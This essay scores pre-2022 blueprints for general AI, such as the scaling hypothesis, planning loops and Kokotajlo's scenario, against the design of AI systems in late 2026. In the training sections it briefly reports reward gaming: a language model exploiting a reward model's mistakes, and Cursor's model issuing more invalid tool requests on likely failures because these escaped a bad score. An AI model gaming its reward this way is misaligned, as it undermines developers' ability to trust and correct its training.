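# How well technical blueprints for general AI written before 2022 anticipated what was built

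## What were the blueprints, and how can they be scored?

A blueprint for general artificial intelligence is a written proposal, formal or informal, that describes the parts of a broadly capable machine and how they would produce its abilities. Researchers, bloggers and forum users wrote many of them in the decades before 2022, when nobody could test them. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within four years companies were selling systems that hold conversations, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. Anyone can now compare the blueprints with real machines.

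In 2012, the researchers Armstrong and Sotala sorted AI predictions into types, one of which, the "plan", is close to a blueprint. A plan is a conditional prediction that if somebody carries out a given method, it will achieve its goal. Their example was building an AI by scanning a human brain. A plan doesn't predict that anyone will try the method. Most blueprints combine a plan with a forecast that people will build the system, and either can be right when the other is wrong.

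These blueprints tend to combine three predictions: what the parts of the system will be, where its ability will come from, and when it will arrive. A forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another, for example by correctly foreseeing a language model joined to a planning program but crediting the planner with ability that came from the model. The date is usually the least informative of the three about architecture, but it is worth checking when it rests on a technical premise, because it then tests that premise. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected affordable computers to rival the human brain some time in the 2020s, a forecast that the essayist Gwern Branwen revived in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Moravec's date rested on the premise that the field was waiting for hardware more than for ideas.

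### The machinery, and GPT-3

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Its input is a set of numbers that represents an image or a piece of text. Each layer of simple units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes on the results, and the last layer produces numbers that represent an answer. A training program sets the weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It runs an example through the network, measures the error in the answer, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes, and moves on to the next example.

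In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a layout for such a network. It works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes how relevant the other tokens are and mixes in information from them in proportion to their relevance. This operation is called attention.

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token. Given the text so far, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its error on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The error is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. To generate text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

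In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. In 2020 the method's best-known successes were game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which the British laboratory DeepMind trained to play Go at a superhuman level without using any human games. Much of the disagreement between the blueprints is about whether and how engineers would combine reinforcement learning with language models.

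The language model that most of the later authors had in mind was GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented it in May of that year on behalf of OpenAI. It was a transformer with 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and they trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. GPT-2, its predecessor, had 1.5 billion parameters. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, follows from these figures by a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token:

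6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

That agrees with Branwen's figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for the model. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Branwen puts the model's total at only about twice that of AlphaGo Zero.

GPT-3 surprised people because a user could set it a task by typing examples. The user typed a few English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, and the model added the French translation without any change to its parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this by its usual name, in-context learning. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, the behaviour was mostly absent in GPT-2, although the two models had much the same design.

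GPT-3's results were uneven. American readers who had to tell its 200-word news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With a deliberately bad model, they were right 86% of the time. On 374 analogy questions from an old college entrance test, GPT-3 scored 65%, while applicants averaged 57%. It added two-digit numbers without a mistake and got 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones. It could not reverse the letters of a word. Brown and colleagues also reported that it had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and that it sometimes lost coherence or contradicted itself in long passages.

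GPT-3's window, the stretch of text it could take into account at once, held 2,048 tokens, or around 1,400 English words. OpenAI had not trained it on images or by reward, and it produced only text. Anyone who proposed in 2020 to build a general AI on GPT-3 or a bigger successor therefore had to add memory, goals and a means of acting, or expect them to come from much greater scale.

### The proposals

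The texts fall into five families, the simplest of which is scale. Branwen's essay contains the best-known informal statement of the scaling hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can train ever larger versions on varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to reduce the error across all that data. Brown and colleagues were more cautious about GPT-3, and their section on limitations contains a small blueprint that few people read as one. They expected pure prediction to hit limits at some point, and listed as remedies a training objective learned from people, reinforcement learning, and images.

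In *Building AGI Using Language Models* (August 2020), the programmer Leo Gao proposed a planning loop that leaves the language model as it is and puts a search program around it. The program prompts the model to list possible actions and predict how each sequence of actions would turn out, searches over the sequences, and has the model translate the chosen action into code or keystrokes. A running summary in ordinary language serves as the memory.

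Oracles and tools are an older family of blueprints, meant to provide general ability without a machine that acts. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the oracle, an AI that only answers questions. That year Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator, argued for tool AI, which computes and displays options but leaves every action to a person.

Other authors expected ability to come from many systems working together. In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, described a world in which general ability comes from many AI services, with no single mind behind it. *What 2026 looks like*, which Kokotajlo posted on 6 August 2021, is a year-by-year story in which companies arrange many calls to language models into what he named bureaucracies, whose members delegate to one another and check one another's work.

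The last family of blueprints did not start from language models. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in 1984, had people enter common-sense knowledge by hand as logical statements. Seed AI was to be a small program that could rewrite itself into a much more capable one. In 2006 the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit, was asking for money to build it. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole-brain emulation, the scanning and copying of a human brain. Branwen adds an approach, attributed in the essay to DeepMind and called the weak scaling hypothesis, in which researchers would work out the algorithms of a mammalian brain module by module, make each module large, and assemble them at the end.

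Each of these blueprints is a dated text or project from before 2022, and each makes a claim about the parts of a general AI or the source of its ability. They also contradict one another, which is useful for scoring. For example, if general ability comes from one big network trained on text, then hand-entered knowledge was unnecessary and at least one blueprint was wrong.

### How to score a text

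A blueprint has to be split into separate claims before it can be scored, because a single passage can be right about one thing and wrong about another. In his story, Kokotajlo expected the AI assistants of 2026 to come from a merger of language models and game-playing programs, trained first on the board game Diplomacy and then on video games. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said that the two lines of work did merge, but that companies trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research problems instead of games. The merger and the training on games should therefore be scored separately. There is some precedent for this in *The errors, insights, and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), a paper Sotala contributed to, which starts with a scheme for breaking predictions down and then judges five well-known ones.

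The next step is to ask whether informed people disputed the claim when its author made it, because disputed claims can separate good forecasters from bad ones. By 2020 hardly anyone in the field doubted that future AI would use neural networks, so an author who predicted this was right but earns almost no credit. Informed people did disagree about whether scale alone would keep bringing new abilities. Brown and colleagues quote critics who had recently written that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Branwen called the scaling hypothesis deeply unpopular, which was probably a little too pessimistic. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the record of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that several participants expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3.

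The next step is to compare each claim with the systems of late 2026, represented by a fixed list of eight features. A claim is a hit if those systems bear it out, a partial if they bear out only some of it, and a miss if they contradict it. It is open if the evidence does not yet decide the matter but some obtainable evidence would. The score is separate from the credit and does not depend on whether the claim was undisputed or bold.

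When two authors disagreed, another test is to ask which view would have left a believer less surprised by later events, and to count that view as the better one. This test comes from a 2023 review of the long debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether a single AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. The reviewer applied it to the following fifteen years.

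The rule can be stated exactly, using the same arithmetic as the training of a language model. If a view gives probability *p* to what later happened, the surprise for someone who holds that view is −log₂ *p* bits. Suppose one author's view made an outcome 80% likely, a rival's made it 20% likely, and the outcome happened. Their surprises are 0.32 and 2.32 bits, so the first author gains two bits on the second, equivalent to odds of four to one. A statement vague enough to fit every outcome should earn nothing, because it gives readers no reason to move probability from one outcome to another and so leaves them exactly as surprised as people who never read it.

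Almost none of the blueprints contain probabilities, so scorers have to guess what a believer would have expected, and their guesses differ. Readers of the 2023 review disputed several of its verdicts, including the one on whether neural networks can easily exchange what they have learned. The criterion works well when one answer is clearly better supported. If careful people still disagree years after the event, the wording was probably too loose to score as right or wrong, and "partial" or "open" is the accurate entry.

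### Ways to get the score wrong

The most serious danger is a biased choice of texts. Muehlhauser (2019) observed in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that most arguments on the subject rest on anecdote, with believers listing a few old forecasts that look prescient and sceptics listing a few that failed badly. Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* is an obvious candidate for the first list. Scott Alexander, introducing Kokotajlo's next project in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, wrote "He got it all right" before listing exceptions, such as a predicted wave of AI propaganda that had not come. Thousands of people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers in 2026 remember this text largely because so much of it came true. Its accuracy is therefore some evidence of Kokotajlo's skill, but little evidence of how well forecasters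 do in general.

Choosing whole families of blueprints, including Cyc and seed AI, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because even the failures on the list are famous. Blueprints that nobody discussed, right or wrong, are mostly forgotten, and no scoring rule can recover them.

Muehlhauser put vague wording first among the obstacles to learning from old forecasts, since many are too imprecise to judge. Even forecasters who try hard to be concrete can be too vague. Kokotajlo wrote that new chip factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024. He told Collier that he thinks he overestimated how fast they would be built, but that his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to show by how much.

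Web essays are harder to date than printed papers because their authors can keep changing them. Branwen does this on principle and recommends "perpetual drafts" in *About This Website*. The current version of *The Scaling Hypothesis* contains a count of rival models dated October 2020, five months after GPT-3 appeared; a pointer to a scenario from 2025; and an appendix that discusses SayCan, a Google robot system from 2022. In the appendix, Branwen argues that models trained on human text become agents when users prompt them appropriately. That argument would be an impressive forecast for 2020, but it cannot count as one in its present form, because Branwen plainly wrote at least part of it after seeing such a system work. An archived copy can settle a case like this. Without one, it is safest to date a passage by the latest thing it mentions. Kokotajlo's work is easier to score because he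 labelled his later insertions as edits, including one from the day after he posted.

A scorer should also distinguish thought experiments from forecasts. Gao called the planning loop "more a thought experiment" than something about to happen, because GPT-3 was not good enough at modelling the world. Gao named the assumption that bigger models would be better at this as the one most likely to fail, but still saw the design as a concrete path with a non-negligible chance of working. It is fairest to read Gao as claiming that if larger models predict the consequences of actions well, a loop of this kind will turn one into an agent. Engineers have since built such models, so the claim can now be tested, and it would be wrong to mark Gao down because no such agent appeared in 2020. Kokotajlo similarly wrote that he expected the real world to depart quickly from his story.

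He also challenged anyone who would hold the departures against him to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that did better. Branwen similarly asked people who doubted that general AI was near whether they had written down predictions of abilities like GPT-3's. The demand is a fair guard against hindsight, because nearly everything looks foreseeable once it has happened, and a forecast should be compared with what other people wrote down at the time. But failing to foresee a feature of the 2026 systems is still a miss, even if nobody else foresaw it in 2021.

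### Two sentences from one essay

Two sentences from *The Scaling Hypothesis* illustrate the method most clearly. Both are questions without a stated probability, so they differ only in content.

At the end of the introduction, Branwen writes that, depending on investment and compute growth, "the 2020s should be quite interesting—sigmoid or singularity?" A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that climbs and then levels off, so the sentence allows for progress that flattens out, progress that runs away, and, because of its opening condition, anything in between. No report from 2026 could contradict it. It therefore gets no score, not even "open", which is for claims that some evidence could decide.

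Further on, Branwen asks whether GPT-3 will start an arms race in which people soon routinely discuss building an agent around a bidirectional multimodal transformer. The transformer would be a hundred times the size of GPT-3 and trained on a hundred times the data. The agent would learn and plan like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned a model of a game and used it to search through possible moves, and it would practise on thousands of tasks, including coding. Branwen's sentence can be split into at least five claims.

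| Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One transformer handles text, images and other media | Hit | The leading models do |
| The model is bidirectional, using the text on both sides of a gap | Miss | The leading models still write from left to right |
| A hundred times the size and the data | Open | The leading companies publish neither figure |
| Learning and planning in the manner of MuZero | Partial | Reward training came; explicit search over moves, as far as outsiders can tell, did not |
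| The agent trains on a wide range of tasks, including coding | Hit | Companies built such training problems in quantity |

The two correct predictions deserve different amounts of credit. Predicting a multimodal model was not very bold, because Brown and colleagues had already named images as a promising next step. Predicting an agent that practises on a broad range of tasks was bolder, and Branwen expected the whole scheme to strike readers in 2020 as "ludicrously farfetched". The answer given in a note added in October 2025 is "Roughly, yes", and the table supports about that verdict. But the credit belongs to the sentence from 2020, which made claims specific enough to test, including "bidirectional", which turned out to be wrong.

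## What had actually been built by late 2026?

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are language models with ordinary software around them. This software, called the scaffold, feeds the model text and images, runs the commands the model writes, and stores its notes. With a scaffold, a model can work as an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by acting and observing the results. Eight features describe how companies make these systems and how the systems work.

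| | Feature | When it became standard in leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One large pretrained network, a transformer or a close relative, usually with only part of it active for each token | Transformers by 2020, partial activation by 2025 |
| 2 | Training to follow instructions and match human preferences | 2022 |
| 3 | Reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check | 2025 |
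| 4 | A long chain of thought before the answer | 2025 |
| 5 | Use of tools, such as code, a command line and a browser | 2023 as an add-on, 2025 as part of training |
| 6 | Memory kept as text outside the network | 2025 |
| 7 | Many copies working in teams | 2026 |
| 8 | Weights that stay fixed while a version is in use | From the start |

The years are approximate because companies adopted most of the features gradually. GPT-3 had only the first and the last, and it ran its whole network for every token. Anyone describing the present design in 2020 therefore had to foresee the six in between.

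The evidence on the first feature is indirect for the strongest models, because closed laboratories publish little about how they build them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the American company's most capable generally available model for technical work, lists prices, abilities and test scores but no parameter count or layer design. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often publish detailed technical reports. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Because the lag is so short, the closed models probably share the open-weight models' general design, but outsiders can't confirm it.

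### The network

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pretrained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens, 110 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

Most large models now use a mixture of experts, a different layout from GPT-3's. Developers split the biggest block of each layer into many smaller blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them to process each token. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model of this type from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Kimi (2026), that model's successor was the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe two smaller South Korean models with the same layout.

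| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| A.X K2 (2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| Solar Open 2 (2026) | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6.0% |

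All five newer models have more total parameters than GPT-3 but use fewer on each token, so "size" is ambiguous in old forecasts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nine times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but less than a third as many active ones.

The attention operation has changed as well. The original transformer compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Going from GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens to the million tokens that several models now accept would multiply the comparisons by about 240,000. DeepSeek kept the transformer but compressed the information it stores about earlier tokens. For a million-token text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory.

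Other developers have replaced attention in most layers. According to Kimi, 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers use a method called Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report on another model with the same mixture of layers, explains the method. Each of these layers keeps a fixed-size summary instead of a record of every token. When a new token arrives, the layer looks up what the summary already holds under that token's key, compares it with the new value, and adds only the difference, while older information fades. The layer therefore needs the same amount of storage however long the text gets, but details can be lost, so the developers keep full attention in about every fourth layer.

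*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined seven models from 2026 and found that the median one kept full attention in a quarter of its layers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), published in October, presents models that combine transformer layers with Mamba layers, which also use a fixed-size summary. Because "transformer" alone is too narrow a name for the first feature, the table adds "or a close relative". The change matters little for most blueprints, because the hybrids are still deep stacks of layers pretrained on prediction and still contain some full attention.

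Many of these networks handle more than text. Kimi K3 takes in text, images and video within the same model.

### Training after pretraining

A pretrained model continues text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Given a question, it may produce a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the web. Developers correct this first with supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of requests with good answers. Then they ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. If the reward model gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

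1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

A lead of two points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88%. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write answers with high scores. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in early 2022 to make InstructGPT, and found that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Later that year, OpenAI used the same approach to train ChatGPT for conversation.

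A reward model only imitates human judgement, and a language model can learn to exploit its mistakes. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can judge the output instead, by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. Epoch AI dates the first "reasoning models", OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. OpenAI said that it had trained them by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek published an account of this kind of training in January 2025, in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

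For the experiment that made the paper famous, DeepSeek took a pretrained model and gave it no examples of reasoning at all. The model received mathematics problems, coding problems and the like, with an instruction to write its reasoning between two markers and then the answer. It earned a reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the format. The procedure produced a group of answers to each problem and compared them with one another. If *r* is the reward for one answer, that answer's advantage is

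*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success on a hard problem therefore has a large effect on training, while a problem the model always solves has none, because all its answers have zero advantage.

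The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check earlier steps and start over after mistakes, which nobody had programmed or demonstrated. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so the developers trained the finished DeepSeek-R1 on a few thousand readable examples at the start, and for general helpfulness at the end. They also tried searching over possible continuations, as Go programs do, but reported that this didn't work well because a text can continue in far more ways than a Go game can.

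A chain of thought helps because a network does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If it has to give the answer immediately, all the work has to fit within that limit, as when GPT-3 attempted five-digit sums. Writing intermediate steps gives the model more computation and lets it read its own partial results later. Developers now let users choose how much of this reasoning a model does. *Behold Mythos!*, an account of the launch of Claude Fable 5 by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists five levels of reasoning effort and reports that the reasoning is always on and adjusts its length to the request.

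By 2026, the second and third features had partly merged. The August survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by one or more rounds of training on preferences or checkable rewards. The developers of A.X K2 put instructions, human preferences, tool use and safety into one reward system.

DeepSeek also trains separate specialists before it makes the final model. Each specialist is a full copy of the network, trained by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in one domain, such as mathematics, coding or work as an agent. A single new model then learns from all of them. It writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to those of the specialists. The developers of Solar Open 2 merged twelve specialists in this way. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on open-source components,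 lists nine for that model, each for a combination of domain and reasoning effort. Users still receive one general network, so the first feature stands, although specialists were used to make it.

### Tools, memory and teams

A language model can only produce tokens, so it uses a tool by writing a request in an agreed format, for example one that names a command and the file to apply it to. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads next. For a browser or a desktop program, the output may be a screenshot, and the model responds by requesting a click or keystrokes.

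OpenAI added tools to ChatGPT in 2023, but the larger change came when developers made tool use part of reinforcement learning. In 2025, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on many artificial examples of tool use, then with reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. The coding company Cursor describes a similar method in *Composer*, in which its model solves real engineering problems in large codebases during training, using the same search and editing tools as in the finished product. The results of such training show in tests of computer use, where Claude Fable 5.2 scores 89.3% on part of OSWorld 2.1, a set of ordinary desktop tasks.

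Memory takes two forms. The first is the model's context window, which in several leading models is now about 500 times as long as GPT-3's. When a long task fills the window, the scaffold prompts the model to summarise the work so far and continues from the summary, a process engineers call compaction. The second is a store of notes that lasts from one conversation to the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, explains that when a chatbot seems to remember a user, the company has saved information in a separate database, which the model can consult like an attached file. Hou and colleagues describe more elaborate versions, including libraries of reusable skills that an agent writes for itself.

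In a team, one copy of a model leads by writing instructions for other copies, called subagents. Each subagent starts with an empty context, does its part and sends back a result. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.2 could coordinate hundreds of subagents, and sometimes more than a thousand, in engineering work that lasted days. A team can combine different models. Anthropic also sends many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models when its safety filters flag them, so even a single conversation can involve more than one network.

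### Whether the weights stay fixed

The eighth feature is the most likely to have changed by late 2026, because many researchers regard it as the design's main weakness. A person gets better at a job over a month of doing it, but a month of use does not change the weights of a language model built this way. The publication Transformer reported at the start of 2026 that praising a model's work in a chat has no effect on its weights.

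Sources from the second half of 2026 still describe fixed weights as normal. *SoftModel* (2026), an August proposal for networks that grow during use, starts from the observation that developers almost always keep the weights fixed once a model is in service. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish widely used memory features from changes to the weights after release, which they describe as still under research.

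There are good reasons to keep the weights fixed. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned earlier. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on instructions eroded models' knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension and, between one and seven billion parameters, damaged larger models more. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is the loss of its certification, because every benchmark result, safety review and outside approval applies to one exact set of weights. A model that learned from every conversation would also learn from malicious ones.

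The clearest exception comes from Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company collects billions of tokens from people's use of its coding model, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, then tests and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours. Compared with the unmodified model, the updated model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

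The method also created new problems. At first, Cursor threw out examples in which the model made an invalid tool request. Training then made such requests more common on tasks where the model was likely to fail, because they never earned a bad score. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

However, Cursor's model doesn't learn during a conversation. Each version's weights are fixed and are the same for all its users. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual pattern with an imaginary coding assistant that people use for months before the developer updates it. At Cursor, the interval between versions can be a few hours. The table therefore says that weights stay fixed within a version.

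Researchers are trying to get models to update their own weights. Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose a way for models to move knowledge from the context into the weights, and Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, discusses a November paper in which a language model repaired damage to its own parameters. Neither method is part of a leading product, and it is uncertain how much such a product would gain from them. *When Memories Get Good* argues that a long context and good notes can replace weight changes for most practical purposes.

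### One coding task from start to finish

An invented example shows how the features work together. A programmer asks an agent to fix an online shop that subtracts a discount twice when a customer reloads the checkout page. The scaffold puts the request into the context, along with a description of the available tools and a file of notes from earlier sessions. The notes include a reminder that the shop's tests run only when a local database is on.

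The model has been trained to follow instructions, so it treats the request as a task instead of continuing the text. It writes a chain of thought about where the bug could be, then a command to search the code for "discount". The scaffold runs the search and returns fourteen matches. The model reads two of the files and finds a function that subtracts the discount every time the page loads, without checking whether the order already has one.

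Before changing anything, the model writes a short test that loads the page twice and compares the prices. It starts the database, as the note advised, and runs the test, which fails, confirming the fault. This habit of testing fits its training, which rewarded working code. The model adds the missing check and reruns the test, which now passes, but two older tests fail because the shop's gift cards depend on the same function.

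The model starts two subagents. One studies the gift card code, and the other looks for other code that uses the function. Each reads thousands of lines and returns a few sentences, so the lead model's context stays short. On a job lasting many hours, the context would still fill up, and the scaffold would prompt the model to summarize the cause of the problem, the changes so far and the remaining failures. This job is short enough not to need a summary. The model moves the check to a better place, runs all the tests, which pass, and writes a description for the programmer, who reads it and accepts the change.

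Finally, the model adds a line about the gift cards to the notes. Its weights have not changed, so if the programmer opens a new session the next day, the model will have that information only because the scaffold supplies the note.

### How much paid work agents can do

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how far such systems have come. Agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

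The best agent therefore still falls short on nearly three projects in five, although its score is more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier. The agents of October 2025 already had most of the eight features, so the features alone can't explain the rise. An author could have foreseen all eight and still badly misjudged how much work the finished system could do.

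## Did the bet on scale hold up?

OpenAI bet its future on the scaling hypothesis, and Gwern Branwen wrote the best-known defence of it. The defence contains an argument about learning, a formula and several predictions about companies, all of which have since been tested to some degree.

Branwen still edits the essay, but other records show that two important passages date from 2020 and so are genuine forecasts. *The Scaling Hypothesis* is dated 28 May 2020, the day OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper, and first appeared in a newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020). In October 2020 the blog New Savanna (2020) reprinted much of the essay's summary in its current wording, including a doubt that GPT-3 would set off an arms race. Branwen also posted the comparison between OpenAI and DeepMind on a forum in 2020, almost word for word, though without calling DeepMind's view the "weak scaling hypothesis".

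### Why predicting text might teach a model about the world

*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes how a model's error, measured in bits per character, falls during training. An untrained model has an error of 8 bits, the space a computer normally uses to store one character. The error falls to about 5 bits once the model learns which letters are common, to 3 or 4 once it learns to spell, and below 3 once it learns which words occur together. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and somewhere between 1 and 2 a short passage can pass for human writing. People guessing the next character of a text have an error of about 0.7 bits. Branwen offers these figures as illustrations, based on experience with small networks.

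What a model learns early in training improves its predictions on every line of text, while what it learns later helps only occasionally. One of Branwen's examples is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its error. Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, although any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once. Forgetting that a character has died, or expecting ice cream to melt in a freezer, adds even less to the average error. By this stage the model falls short of a human reader mostly in reasoning, common sense and understanding of people, so training can reduce the error further only by teaching it those things.

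Branwen argued that a large enough network with enough data would learn to add rather than memorise sums, because adding would become the most compact way to predict the answers. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would take up, so memorising is more efficient at first. But the web contains far more sums than that, and the list keeps growing while the procedure stays the same size. GPT-3 only partly fits this account, since it was perfect on two-digit sums and mostly failed on five-digit ones. Branwen attributed some of the failure to how OpenAI had split numbers into tokens, and pointed out that adding commas improved the five-digit results.

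Branwen wrote that the argument "never struck me as convincing". The argument shows that a perfect predictor of human text would have to understand what it reads, but not that any real training run will produce one. Training might need more text than exists, or a network far too large to build. The model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or its design might limit it to mediocre performance. Logic alone can't rule out any of these. Branwen changed position because measurements showed that the error was still falling as predicted at GPT-3's size.

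### What the formula predicts

The schedule was a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute. Researchers led by Jared Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, had published several in January 2020. Branwen used the version in the GPT-3 paper, where *C* is training compute in petaflop/s-days:

loss = 2.57 × *C*^−0.048.

For GPT-3, *C* is 3,640 and the loss comes to about 1.73. A model with a thousand times the compute would reach

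2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048 ≈ 1.24.

Because the exponent is small, error falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times the compute removes about a tenth of the error, and halving the error takes nearly two million times the compute. Branwen guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a person's and calculated that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost roughly ten trillion dollars at 2020 prices.

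The essay compares these numbers with GPT-2 incorrectly. It gives GPT-2 a loss of 3.3 and concludes that GPT-3 cut the loss in half. GPT-2 was about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of ten. Scaling laws normally use natural logarithms, which put GPT-2's loss at 2.3, so the fall to 1.73 is only a quarter. The formula also implies that going from the tens of petaflop/s-days OpenAI used for GPT-2 to the 3,640 it used for GPT-3 should reduce the loss by a fifth to a quarter.

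The correction helps Branwen's case. A thousandfold increase would lower the loss by another 28%, so the next step would be at least as large as the one that had just surprised people, though the essay makes it look much smaller.

No one can tell from a loss of 1.24 what the model can do. Branwen asked what a model with that loss would have learned and answered, "I don't know." The loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, most of it easy to predict, so an important ability may barely change it, as the pronoun example shows. It also measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, which is no longer what developers want most from a finished model. Training a model to answer questions can make it far more useful while making it worse at continuing web pages.

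### A disappointed reader

Some informed people thought GPT-3 showed rather little. In the same week, nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous writer who worked on language software and was a keen user of GPT-2, published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*. The post argued that GPT-3 was just a larger transformer, and that everyone already knew larger transformers did better.

The more serious complaint was that loss improved smoothly with size while scores on actual tasks did not. On many tests, including one that asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, scores had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters and were still well below those of smaller models given extra training for the test. nostalgebraist expected people always to prefer extra training to a prompt full of examples, and thought that a general AI with a transformer inside would need some better way to draw out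 the model's knowledge. GPT-3's arithmetic results were also unconvincing, because OpenAI had shown the model fifty solved sums before each test, and someone who can add shouldn't need that many examples.

One reader replied that scores on eight tests had been flat or erratic before they climbed, so other flat curves might climb later too. nostalgebraist read most of those climbs as noise. Another reader pointed out that a user, Matt Brockman, had since closed half the gap on the word-meaning test only by writing better prompts, which suggests that some of the flatness came from OpenAI's prompts.

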